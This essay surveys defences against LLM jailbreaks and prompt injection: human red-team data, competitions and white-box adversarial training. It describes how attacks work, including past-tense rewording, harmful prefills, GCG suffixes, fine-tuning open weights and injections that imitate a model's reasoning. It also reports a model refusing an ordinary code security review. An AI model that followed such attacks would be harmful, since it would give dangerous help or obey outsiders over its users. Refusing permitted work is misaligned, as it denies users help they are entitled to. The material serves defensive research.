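# Whether Red-Team Data and White-Box Optimisation Can Protect Language Models from Jailbreaks at Scale

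## Jailbreaks, defences and what it means for a defence to scale

A large language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, a stage called pretraining, and then train it again to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. The result is an aligned language model. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes an aligned model give harmful help it was trained to refuse.

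Jailbreaks for ChatGPT began to circulate on social media soon after its release in 2022. Developers respond mainly by red-teaming, which means attacking a system, with people or software, to find its failures before others do. They then train the model on those failures. Whether this can keep up with new jailbreaks is disputed. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), which announced an automated red-teamer, called current approaches unscalable and a bottleneck. OpenAI was presenting a replacement, so it had an interest in that conclusion. Testing the claim requires understanding how refusal works and what "scalable" would mean.

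### How a model learns to refuse

Developers usually combine several kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect prompts paired with good answers, including harmful requests paired with refusals, and adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) until such answers become likely. In preference optimisation, a person or another model picks the better of two answers, and training makes the preferred one more likely. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains the language model directly on these pairs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses the comparisons to train a separate reward model, then has the language model write its own answers and reinforces those that the reward model scores highly.

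Supervised training on attacks requires a complete demonstration of the right answer to each one, whereas reinforcement learning requires only the malicious prompt and a way to reward safe behaviour (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-Red*). Reinforcement learning can therefore use a large supply of attacks as training data without anyone writing the ideal replies.

OpenAI's training method for GPT-5 uses both stages. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, first add a written safety policy to each prompt and have a reasoning model consult it before answering. A second model discards unsafe answers. They then train the model on the remaining answers, with the policy removed from the prompts, so that it learns to reason from the policy without being shown it. In the reinforcement stage, each answer earns a reward *r* = *h* ×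 *s*, where *h* is the helpfulness score and *s* the safety score, both between 0 and 1. A seriously unsafe answer therefore earns nothing, however helpful, and a curt refusal earns little because its helpfulness score is low.

Earlier OpenAI models learned a cruder rule of either complying or refusing based on the user's apparent intent. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the weakness with two questions that ask for the same technical details about setting off pyrotechnics from a distance. OpenAI's o3, which had undergone refusal training, answered the neutrally worded question in full but refused the one that sounded malicious.

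### Why jailbreaks still work

A jailbreak exploits the same gap deliberately. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes jailbreaking as a failure of invariance, in which the model's answer changes with the framing of a request even though the harmful intent stays the same.

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, gave two reasons for this that researchers still use. The first is competing objectives. A model is trained to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and a prompt can set the first two against the third, for instance by demanding a style of answer in which a refusal would be out of place. The second is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers a far wider range of text than safety training does, so a model may be able to follow a request in an obscure encoding or language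 without having been trained to refuse it there. Attacks based on these two ideas succeeded on over 96% of the harmful prompts that Wei and colleagues tried against leading models of early 2023, including all 32 that they had adapted from the developers' own red-teaming. Those models are long obsolete, but the argument remains relevant because a larger model still has several objectives and may gain more abilities that its safety data doesn't cover.

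A year later, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) offered a more mechanical explanation, finding that alignment mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat, an aligned model from Meta, opened with one of two stock phrases in 96.1% of its answers to a set of harmful instructions. The unaligned version of the same model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of those instructions, but when the researchers forced it to begin with an apology and a refusal, the figure fell to 2.1%, so most of the apparent safety came from the opening. When the researchers instead supplied the first several tokens of a harmful answer, aligned models that had almost never complied did so more than half the time.

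Qi and colleagues trace this to training. Supervised examples never show the assistant starting to answer a harmful request and then refusing. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never reaches the middle of a harmful answer, so it isn't penalised for what it would have written there. Meanwhile, the tendency to continue whatever text has begun, which the model learned in pretraining, stays intact. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) locates the conflict between this tendency and refusal in particular attention heads, components that move information between tokens. The paper sorts them into safety heads and continuation heads by how often attacks succeeded after each one was disabled.

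Shallowness can be at least partly fixed. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a staged form of preference training that suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer. Models trained this way also resisted attacks that supply the opening words of the answer. Deeper refusals probably help less against harmful requests reworded so that the model does not classify them as harmful.

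### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Some of the strongest recent evidence concerns a different attack, prompt injection, in which text, often hidden in a web page or file, makes a model follow an outsider's instructions instead of its user's or developer's. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate has hidden a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. The model receives the request and the CV as one run of tokens, with no built-in boundary between instructions and data, so it may obey the candidate.

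Willison (2024), a software developer and blogger, complained that people kept confusing the terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection". In a jailbreak the user is normally the attacker and the answer itself is harmful, while in the CV case the user is the victim and approving a CV is an ordinary act. The two attacks are easy to confuse because both work through text and can take endless forms. Wallace and colleagues add a borderline case, the "direct" injection, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions.

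Injections are also easier to score than jailbreaks. A program can check whether an agent sent a forbidden email, but whether an answer is harmful is a matter of judgement. Automated training therefore gets a cleaner signal from injections, and results for one kind of attack may not hold for the other. GPT-Red's headline results are about injections, though its designers also considered jailbreaks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tests defences against both.

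### What an attacker or a defender can see

White-box access means access to a model's weights, gradients or internal activations, while black-box access is limited to its inputs and outputs. When a model refuses a harmful request, a black-box attacker can reword the request, read the reply and try again. A white-box attacker can also compute gradients, which estimate how much each possible change to the prompt would raise the probability of a compliant answer, and use them to choose which changes to try. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) uses gradients in this way to find a string to append to the request.

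Access to the weights matters for defenders too. A developer who has them can run the gradient search against its own model and train on the results. This is one form of adversarial training, in which a model is trained on attacks built to defeat it so that it learns to resist them. A company that rents the model through an interface can do little more than check its inputs and outputs.

The distinction between white-box and black-box attacks is not always clear in practice. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes that some black-box attackers see a model's confidence scores while others see only its final decision, and that an attacker without access can build attacks on a substitute model and hope they transfer to the target. GPT-Red does not use the target's weights, but it often receives the probabilities the target assigned to its own tokens, which is more information than an ordinary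 user gets.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access and can fine-tune the model as well as search for jailbreak prompts. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and six small updates raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. Fine-tuning is not a jailbreak, because it changes the model rather than the prompt, but it limits what refusal training can achieve once the weights are public.

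### Counting successes

Researchers score attacks and defences by attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer within a stated number of tries. A judge, either a person or another model, decides whether an answer is harmful, without a formal definition of harm to apply. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with older work on image classifiers, where an attack succeeded if the classifier gave the wrong label.

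The number of tries and the judge's threshold can both change the result enormously. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of giving at least partial help on each try at any harmful request, and a 0.1% chance of giving complete instructions. One judge counts partial help as a success, while a stricter judge counts only complete instructions. If tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, where *p* is the chance of success on a single try.

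| Tries per request | Success rate, lenient judge | Success rate, strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 392 | 98% | 32% |

The model is the same in every cell, but a developer could report 0.1% and an attacker 98%, both calculated correctly.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a study that credited one attack with an 89% success rate on a Llama 2 model and GCG with 31%. The study had scored the first attack on the best of 392 answers to each request, but GCG on a single answer. They also gave Llama 2 7B Chat plain harmful requests, without any jailbreak, 50 times each at a setting that makes its answers more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as harmful. The best jailbreak in a large published evaluation had scored 88% on that model with a similar number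 of tries, though with a different judge. Much of an attack's apparent success may therefore come from repeated tries rather than from the design of the attack.

The one-try success rate and the number of tries do not determine the best-of-many rate, because some requests are more likely to succeed than others. If a model always answers one request in a hundred and never answers the other ninety-nine, its success rate is 1% after either one try or 392. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this. More random settings left the average one-try rate roughly unchanged, except at the extremes, but spread the risk over more requests, so the best-of-many rate rose.

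A model can also achieve a genuinely low attack success rate by refusing every request, but that would make it useless. Stronger defences usually increase over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, so an attack success rate means little unless a measure of over-refusal accompanies it. Judges also make mistakes, more often on some systems than on others.

### Four tests of scale

A defence can do well on a benchmark and still fail to protect a model that millions of people use and that its developer replaces within months. Four tests show whether a defence that does well on a benchmark would also protect such a model.

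The first requirement is coverage, which means that a defence has to stop attacks nobody has written down. Work on image classifiers could limit the attacker to tiny changes in the pixels. Rando and colleagues point out that language models have no comparable limit, since any text might draw out a harmful answer, and so no list of attacks can be complete. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, report that models with adversarial training still answer harmful requests when someone translates them or puts them in the past tense. Rando and colleagues do not accept the more hopeful view that a flat prohibition might be simpler to enforce, because an attacker can split a harmful task into questions that look harmless one by one. That view rests on a contrast with image classifiers, which must recognise a cat in some pictures and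 not in others, whereas a language model should never explain how to build a bomb, whatever the context.

A defence passes the cost test if the defender's costs grow more slowly than the attacker's. In the example above, an attacker with a 1% chance per try needs about 69 tries for even odds of success. If the defender cuts that chance to 0.1%, the attacker needs about 693. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the tenfold improvement cost. The defender has the advantage of paying once to protect every user, but attackers can also share costs if someone finds a universal jailbreak, one method that works for most or all harmful requests. Defence can be expensive. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red with computing power on the scale of some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs.

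Because models change so often, a defence should keep working on the next model or be easy to rebuild for it. The kind of attack in the training data affects this. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* that optimised strings overfit the model used to produce them. In one of their cases, a GCG string accounted for 63% of the influence on how a small Llama model interpreted the request, but only 35% for a larger model in the same family, which could again identify the harmful words. This weaker effect helps protect the larger model, but it is a problem for a developer who hopes to reuse such strings as training data.

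The last consideration is whether a defended model stays useful. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (Chen, Liu and Cao, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect some loss of usefulness. It studies small changes to a prompt's numerical representation that push the model from refusing towards answering, even though the model still represents the prompt as harmful. Some of these weak points arise from fixed parts of the architecture. To cancel them, the model's flexible parts would have to counteract the fixed ones while still producing ordinary answers, and these two demands compete. The result depends on assumptions about how a model represents harm, and it concerns continuous changes that nobody can type directly. It makes a perfect defence with no loss of usefulness look unlikely, but it doesn't show how much usefulness a good defence must give up.

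There are four competing views on which defence comes closest to passing. Those who favour human data hold that people find the attacks that matter in practice, and that a model trained on enough of them will learn to resist similar ones. Supporters of white-box training argue that gradients uncover failures no person would think of, so a model trained against them faces something closer to the worst case. Supporters of automated attackers would train software to attack through queries alone, so that the supply of attacks grows with computing power and the attacks get harder as the defender improves. Advocates of outside guards accept that the model will sometimes fail, and surround it with filters and classifiers that developers can update without retraining it.

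## The case for training on human red-team data

The case for human data starts with the jailbreaks that first spread on social media, which people wrote in ordinary language. A developer can pay people to attack a model, or collect attacks they have already made, and train the model on the results. It is doubtful whether a model that has learned to refuse those attacks will also refuse new ones.

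### Paid attackers

Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) covers the whole process, from hiring to retesting. The researchers recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, nearly all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker chose a topic, tried over about four turns to get an AI assistant to say something harmful, and then rated the attempt's success from 0 to 4. At every turn the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. The researchers left the definition of harm to the workers.

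The researchers trained a preference model on those choices to predict which of two replies a worker would find less harmful, and used its scores in two defences. In rejection sampling, the assistant drafted 16 replies to each message and the worker saw only the two with the best scores. The other defence, reinforcement learning from human feedback, used the scores as rewards.

Workers then attacked the defended assistants without knowing which version they faced. Assistants trained with reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they grew from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters (weights), while undefended ones did not. Rejection sampling gave the strongest protection at every size, but those assistants tended to stay harmless by being evasive. The results favour human data, with the reservation that the same pool of workers, following the same instructions, supplied both the training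 attacks and the test attacks.

The attacks were cheap to collect. Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, so at those rates the 38,961 attacks in the published dataset would cost about $58,000 to $74,000 in pay. About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attacks, so they were probably less varied than one would expect from the number of workers.

### Chat logs and competitions

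Crowdworkers are paid to attack a model and may give up sooner than users who want the answer. For *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), researchers at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and elsewhere searched two public collections of chatbot conversations for jailbreaks that users had written on their own initiative. They identified 35 tactics by hand, then used GPT-4 to look for those and for new ones, such as cloaking a harmful request in humour, in nearly 17,000 prompts. GPT-4 found about 105,000 uses of a tactic, which fell into some 5,700 distinct groups. The average prompt combined six tactics, compared with fewer than two in a sample of Anthropic's public safety data. Part of that difference arose because the researchers had kept only prompts that drew a harmful answer from a lightly trained model.

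People supplied only the ideas for the training set that followed. Language models turned direct requests into 82,728 jailbreaks by applying two to seven of the tactics at a time, and GPT-3.5 wrote the refusals. The researchers added direct harmful requests and two sets of harmless prompts, one resembling harmful requests and the other resembling jailbreaks, which brought the total to 262,000 examples.

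They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 200,000 of these examples and 300,000 general ones. The resulting model gave harmful answers to 1.7% of new jailbreaks built the same way as the training examples, compared with 60.4% for a model trained on an older general mix that contained some refusals. On a separate collection of human-written jailbreak templates, the rates were 14.0% and 49.7%. This second comparison is better evidence that training on human tactics prevents most, though not all, failures, because the templates were not produced by the method used to make the training data.

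The harmless examples were essential. A model trained only on the harmful half of the data refused 54.4% of harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks, while the model trained on all four kinds refused 1.6%. More safety examples also helped, with diminishing returns. Adding 2,000 to a general mix made a large difference, but raising the rate of satisfactory answers above 95% took up to 60,000.

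Public competitions are the third and largest source of human attacks. Gray Swan AI, a security company, runs them with the UK government's AI Security Institute, and leading developers sponsor them. The targets are agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or a web browser, and many of the attacks are prompt injections rather than jailbreaks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest in spring 2025 that covered 22 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller contest later in 2025 that covered 13 models, in which most attacks also had to leave no trace in the agent's final reply.

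| Source | People | Attempts | Successes | Published payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues | 324 | 38,961 | Rated from 0 to 4 | $7.50–$9.50 per five conversations |
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million | Over 62,000 | $171,800 in prizes |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 | $40,000 in prizes |

Prize money came to less than $3 per successful attack in the first contest and less than $5 in the second. The full cost was higher because the organisers also had to build scenarios, run the models and judge the entries. After the second contest, they gave each participating laboratory the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, which developers can use as training data. The contest has since become a regular event. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model from the developer Reflection,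 counts six rounds up to August 2026 and describes a larger bug bounty for injections against commercial agents.

But the supply of successful attacks shrinks as a model improves. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, people made 19,600 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro and succeeded in 8.5% of them, or nearly 1,700. They made 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 and succeeded in 0.5%, so Anthropic would have had about 60 new failures to learn from after three weeks of public effort. Offering more prizes would bring in more, and successes kept accumulating at a fairly steady rate throughout the contest, but each one takes more of people's time on a stronger model. Skill is also scarce. The most widely applicable template in the contest, which presented the agent's situation as a simulation, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, and a single participant contributed every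 version of it.

### What people found that software missed

The strongest argument for paying human red-teamers is that they have repeatedly broken models that had passed automated tests. Ganguli and colleagues found a mild example. Anthropic's earlier tests with fixed prompts had suggested that instructing a model to be helpful, honest and harmless made it considerably safer, but the instructed models were not significantly harder for live attackers to break than plain ones.

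Two years later, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) reported a much starker case in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. They hired experienced red-teamers to attack four defences built on a small Llama 3 model. The attackers worked only through a chat window and could not see the model's weights or probabilities. For each of 240 harmful requests, one person had up to 30 minutes to get an answer, and up to two others could try if the first attempt fell short in certain ways. Human reviewers and GPT-4o then checked the apparent successes.

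People succeeded on 70.4% of the requests against CYGNET, a closed defence from Gray Swan. CYGNET's designers had reported 0% for every automated attack they tried, but the two figures come from different set-ups because the researchers could not run their own automated attacks on CYGNET. On the three open defences, where they could, people beat the combined result of six automated attacks by 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points. A successful attack took 13 to 17 minutes on average. The automated results also ranked the defences in the wrong order, since CYGNET had resisted automated attacks better than RR, an open defence from the same earlier paper, but people broke CYGNET more often.

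It is hard to say how much of this was due to human ingenuity. The human attackers could hold a conversation with the model, whereas each automated attack had to work in a single prompt, and about 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one turn. An automated attack that was allowed several turns might have done as well. Li and colleagues warned against treating the results as a one-to-one comparison, and noted that human attacks cost orders of magnitude more than automated ones.

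Later work suggests that the extra turns and the quality of the software mattered a great deal. By the end of 2025, researchers could generate whole conversations automatically. In *Automating Deception* (2025), giving GPT-4o the earlier turns raised the attacks' success rate by about 12 percentage points on average, although Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted nearly all of them. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker that reads each reply before writing the next message, much as a person would.

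Wallace and colleagues have now compared models with human attackers directly. They took scenarios from the late-2025 injection contest, removed the human attacks and had models write new ones. With a single attack, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human contestants, although it had no special training as an attacker and could not query the target. GPT-Red did far better than either. The 70.4% result was therefore a fair assessment of the automated tests of 2024, and it is still a reason not to trust a defence that has faced only weak attackers, but it no longer supports the view that people are the strongest attackers available. The newer comparison covers only injections into scenarios that people had already designed, and Wallace and colleagues point out that people may still find situations and classes of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

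### The past-tense test

The case for training on human red-team data depends on finding attacks, and on a model trained on enough of them learning to refuse similar ones. The best-known evidence against the second part comes from a very simple test. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword 100 harmful requests as questions about how people used to do such things, allowing up to 20 rewordings per request.

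GPT-4o's rate of harmful answers rose from 1% for direct requests to 88% for reworded ones, and a single rewording per request was enough to reach 57%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 0% to 53%, and a small Llama 3 model's from 0% to 27%. A stricter judge lowered GPT-4o's figure to 65%, still a very large increase for a change in grammar. Two early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, reached 84% and 78%, although their answers were often vaguer and less useful to an attacker. The weakness also affected R2D2, a model adversarially trained against GCG rather than on human attacks, which reached 98%.

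These models had learned from their training. GPT-4o resisted almost all of a set of published GCG strings that worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo nearly half the time, but it was more vulnerable than GPT-3.5 Turbo to harmful requests reworded in the past tense. Its developer had apparently defended it against a known attack but not against a related one. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that safety datasets may contain more harmful requests about the future or hypothetical events than about the past, since rewording requests in the future tense worked less well. They could not check this because the datasets are secret.

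They then tried to fix this by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on past-tense versions of 50 requests, paired with refusals and mixed with ordinary conversations. They tested it on the other 50 and measured how often it refused harmless requests on similar topics.

| Refusals in the training mix | Past-tense attack success rate | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
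| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

Once someone has noticed a jailbreak pattern, a few hundred examples can teach a model to refuse requests that use it, including requests that were not in the training set. Over-refusal was high in this experiment, but adding innocent questions about the past, similar to the harmless lookalikes in *WildTeaming at Scale*, might reduce it. Human data of this kind does not show developers which pattern to add next, so someone has to notice it first. Developers had not noticed, or at least had not fixed, the past-tense weakness in the leading models of mid-2024.

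Newer models do better against known attacks. 0DIN, a vendor of a jailbreak scanner, tested a catalogue of them on three generations of Anthropic models. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* reports that 130 attacks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and at least 11 on Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum because 0DIN lost access to the model before finishing the test. The count would fall if developers kept training on newly published attacks, but filters or other changes in training could also explain the drop.

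Rewording has also become less reliable, but progress is uneven. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested a family of attacks that rewrote each request once in persuasive terms, without feedback. These succeeded in 3.00% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.42% on Fable 5. On the later Fable 5.1 the rate rose to 7.63%, close to the 8.75% for an attack that searched adaptively. All these rates are far below the 57% that a single past-tense rewording achieved on GPT-4o, although the attacks, requests and judges differ. The rise from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 suggests that protection may not accumulate from one model to the next, so developers may have to check old weaknesses again with each new model.

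Research on the past-tense attack continues with *PAST2HARM* (2026), which adapts it to models that handle images as well as text. Small changes of wording can still decide whether a frontier model helps. In an account that Willison quoted in June 2026, Fable 5 refused to review some code for security issues. The researchers then asked it to fix the code, and took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that tested the fixes. Willison put the word "jailbreak" in quotation marks, and fixing code is an ordinary request, but the refusal still depended on whether the researchers asked for a review or a fix.

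### Training data or test data

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI conclude from failures of this kind that the attack datasets developers usually train on are all too small, whether the attacks come from human red-teamers, prompted language models or real incidents. They argue that a model rewarded for resisting these attacks quickly overfits to their patterns and remains vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red adds that human exercises take a long time to design and run, and cannot produce attacks in the volume and variety that training needs. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft, who were also introducing an automated attacker, criticise static sets of prompts on much the same grounds.

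The past-tense study supports these critics on one point. Its fine-tuned models learned to refuse the pattern in their new examples, but nothing in the experiment suggests that they became more robust to other attacks. *WildTeaming at Scale* supports a weaker version of the argument. Training on thousands of varied tactics helped against a separate collection of jailbreaks, so a broad human dataset can teach a model more than the exact attacks it contains. But the benefit was smaller outside the dataset than inside it, and none of the attackers in those tests was adapting to the new model. The complaint applies to any fixed dataset, whoever writes it. Most of the WildTeaming jailbreaks came from language models, and they would go out of date as quickly as human-written ones.

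Defenders of human red-teaming can reply that it is mainly valuable for finding new classes of attack, which software can then produce in many variations. The history of one attack fits this argument well. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* lists, among the common successful strategies of spring 2025, text that imitates the model's private reasoning, so that the model mistakes an attacker's conclusion for its own. In the contest later that year, this strategy had the highest success rate of the 27 that Dziemian and colleagues identified. OpenAI credits an early version of GPT-Red with discovering a "novel class" of attacks that work the same way, and these succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025. But people had found the basic idea months before. Either OpenAI had not trained GPT-5.1 on their examples or the examples were not enough, and it took many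 automated variations to bring the rate down in later models.

OpenAI says it will continue to use human and outside red-teamers alongside GPT-Red. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reports that his team of experts has found a universal jailbreak for every frontier model it has tested, although the work has become much harder.

Human attacks are also useful for measurement. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes how the company does this. It decides which risks matter most, recruits people with suitable expertise, gives them a particular version of the model and asks them to document what they find. Staff then decide which findings break existing policies and turn the good examples into an automated test for later models. OpenAI acknowledged two limits that have become more pressing since. A campaign captures only the risks present when it is run, and judging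 whether an answer is dangerous takes more expertise as models become more knowledgeable.

The results for GPT-5.6 already show the first limit. When Wallace and colleagues replayed the human attacks from the 2025 contest, none worked, but new attacks that GPT-Red wrote for the same kind of scenario succeeded in just under 4% of attempts. A model that blocks all the old human attacks may therefore still have weaknesses, and those attacks can no longer be used to distinguish a good model from a better one. This is why Dziemian and colleagues planned to repeat their contest with new scenarios and current models.

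Prompts that a company curates for one subject can remain informative for longer, at least for weaker models. In September 2026 Scale AI tested six models on 1,849 human-written prompts about cyber misuse. The prompts covered eight kinds of attacker capability, such as reconnaissance and data theft, and 20 tactics for winning a model's cooperation. A language model judged the answers, counting a violation when an answer was both offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the worst model, which was open-weight, produced violations on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the two best were below 1%.

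Scale AI sells this kind of testing, so it has an interest in showing that models differ and that human-written prompts reveal the difference. But a gap between 44% and 1% is too large to dismiss as marketing, and a company choosing between models can act on it. The two leaders each had a rate below 1%, which means at most 18 violations, too few to rank them with much confidence. Every prompt was also a single message, a format that Scale AI's own researchers had called insufficient in 2024, when Li and colleagues got most of their jailbreaks by continuing the conversation. Oathout and colleagues therefore advise developers to test a model as an agent that writes and runs code, and to have security experts judge what it builds.

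## The case for white-box adversarial training

A developer who trains a model on human-written attacks has to wait for someone to think of them. In white-box adversarial training, the developer instead defines a set of changes that an attacker may make to a prompt, uses the model's gradients to search that set for the most damaging change, and trains the model to refuse the changed prompt. If the search found the worst case and the model still refused, every other attack in the set would fail too, including those no one had thought of.

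### The worst case as a training target

The method comes from work on image classifiers. Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, give its objective, which in plain notation is:

min over *θ* of E [ max over *δ* in *T*(*x*) of *L*( *f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*), *y* ) ]

Here *x* is an input from the training data, *y* is the right answer, *θ* is the model's weights and *T*(*x*) is the set of allowed changes *δ*. The loss *L* is high when the output of the model *f* is far from *y*, and E is the average over the training data. The inner step holds the weights fixed and searches for the change that maximises the loss. The outer step then holds that change fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The search has to start again after each weight update, because the old attack may no longer be the worst one.

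Language models need a different loss, since a request has no single correct answer and the attacker wants one particular kind of wrong one. Each training example therefore contains a harmful request *x*, a refusal *y* and a harmful answer *ŷ*. The inner search looks for the change that makes *ŷ* most likely, and the outer update minimises the sum of three terms:

- the toward loss, −log *p*(*y* | *x* + *δ*), which falls as the refusal becomes more likely under attack;
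- the away loss, log *p*(*ŷ* | *x* + *δ*), which falls as the harmful answer becomes less likely under attack;
- the utility loss, −log *p*(*y*′ | *x*′), where *x*′ is an ordinary request and *y*′ a helpful answer to it.

Without the utility loss, a model could do very well by refusing everything.

The promise of protection against unlisted attacks covers only those in *T*(*x*), and it holds only if the search is good, because a weak search may miss the worst attack. Training does not directly address attacks outside the set. The main methods differ mostly in what they put in *T*(*x*), and that choice largely determines how much compute they need.

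### Searching over tokens

The most literal choice is to let the attacker add any string of tokens to the request. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG, which searches these strings. It looks for one that makes the model begin its response by agreeing to help, because a model that has begun that way tends to continue.

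Tokens are discrete, so an attacker can't make a word slightly more like another word and see whether the model's answer improves. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 possible 20-token strings, and even changing one token at a time gives 640,000 options at each step. GCG uses the gradient to shortlist the most promising replacements at each position. The gradient only roughly estimates each replacement's effect, so GCG tests a random sample of them on the model, keeps the best one and repeats. On Vicuna-7B, a small open model, GCG produced harmful answers to 99 of 100 requests. Some of the strings also worked on commercial models that the search had not used.

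The many trial runs make GCG slow. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) report in *HarmBench* that a single attack on a 7-billion-parameter model takes 20 minutes on one A100, a data-centre GPU. A training run needs thousands of attacks, and each update to the weights makes the earlier ones out of date.

Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2) keeps a pool of 180 attacks and continually improves them instead of starting afresh at every step. At each of 500 training steps, it takes eight attacks from the pool, runs five steps of GCG on each against the current model, and then updates the weights with toward, away and utility losses. Every 50 steps, it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. Training took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours. Generating eight new attacks at every step, at 20 minutes each, would have taken more than 1,300 GPU-hours for the attacks alone.

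R2D2 resisted GCG better than any other model-level defence in the *HarmBench* comparison. GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests against the R2D2 model, compared with about 30% for Meta's Llama 2 chat models, the next most resistant. R2D2 also lowered the success rate of every other attack that Mazeika and colleagues tried, relative to a similar model without it. That is evidence for the principle, since the training had used only GCG. But the gains were smaller against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which a language model keeps rewording the request in ordinary English. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that training might need to include several kinds of attack.

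They also reported only a modest loss of quality, with a score of 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, against 6.5 for a comparable model. But this score did not reflect a serious problem. When Xhonneux and colleagues gave the R2D2 model 40 simple harmless requests, phrased as commands like those in the training data, it answered only 42.5% of them and refused even to tell a story. The model refused mainly when the requests included the formatting that marks a user's turn in a chat. Researchers usually run standard knowledge tests without that formatting, so those tests had not revealed the problem.

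### Perturbing embeddings

Before a language model processes a token, it looks up the token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. Embeddings can change by any amount, so an attacker with white-box access can follow the gradient instead of testing hundreds of replacement tokens. Continuous adversarial training uses this method, with a *T*(*x*) that contains every shift of the prompt's embeddings up to a small fixed distance *ε*.

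In a toy model of the method, a prompt is one token whose embedding *e* has two numbers. The model complies with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), where the score *s* = *w* · *e* + *b* depends on the weights *w* = (3, 4) and *b* = 0. A harmful request has the embedding (−0.4, −0.2), so its score is −1.2 − 0.8 = −2 and the model complies 12% of the time. An attacker can move the embedding by at most 0.5. The score rises fastest in the direction of *w*, so the most harmful move is 0.5 × (3, 4)/5 = (0.3, 0.4). This changes the embedding to (−0.1, 0.2) and raises the score to 0.5, so the model complies 62% of the time.

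The outer update could lower *b* to −2.5, which brings the attacked request back to 12%. But this also lowers the score of a harmless request at (0.5, 0.2), which the model used to answer 91% of the time. The utility loss penalises that change and favours weights that separate the two requests better, such as *w* = (9, 4) and *b* = −3. The last row of the table uses the worst move recomputed against the new weights.

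| Weights | Harmful request | Harmful request, worst move | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w* = (3, 4), *b* = 0 | 12% | 62% | 91% |
| *w* = (3, 4), *b* = −2.5 | 1% | 12% | 45% |
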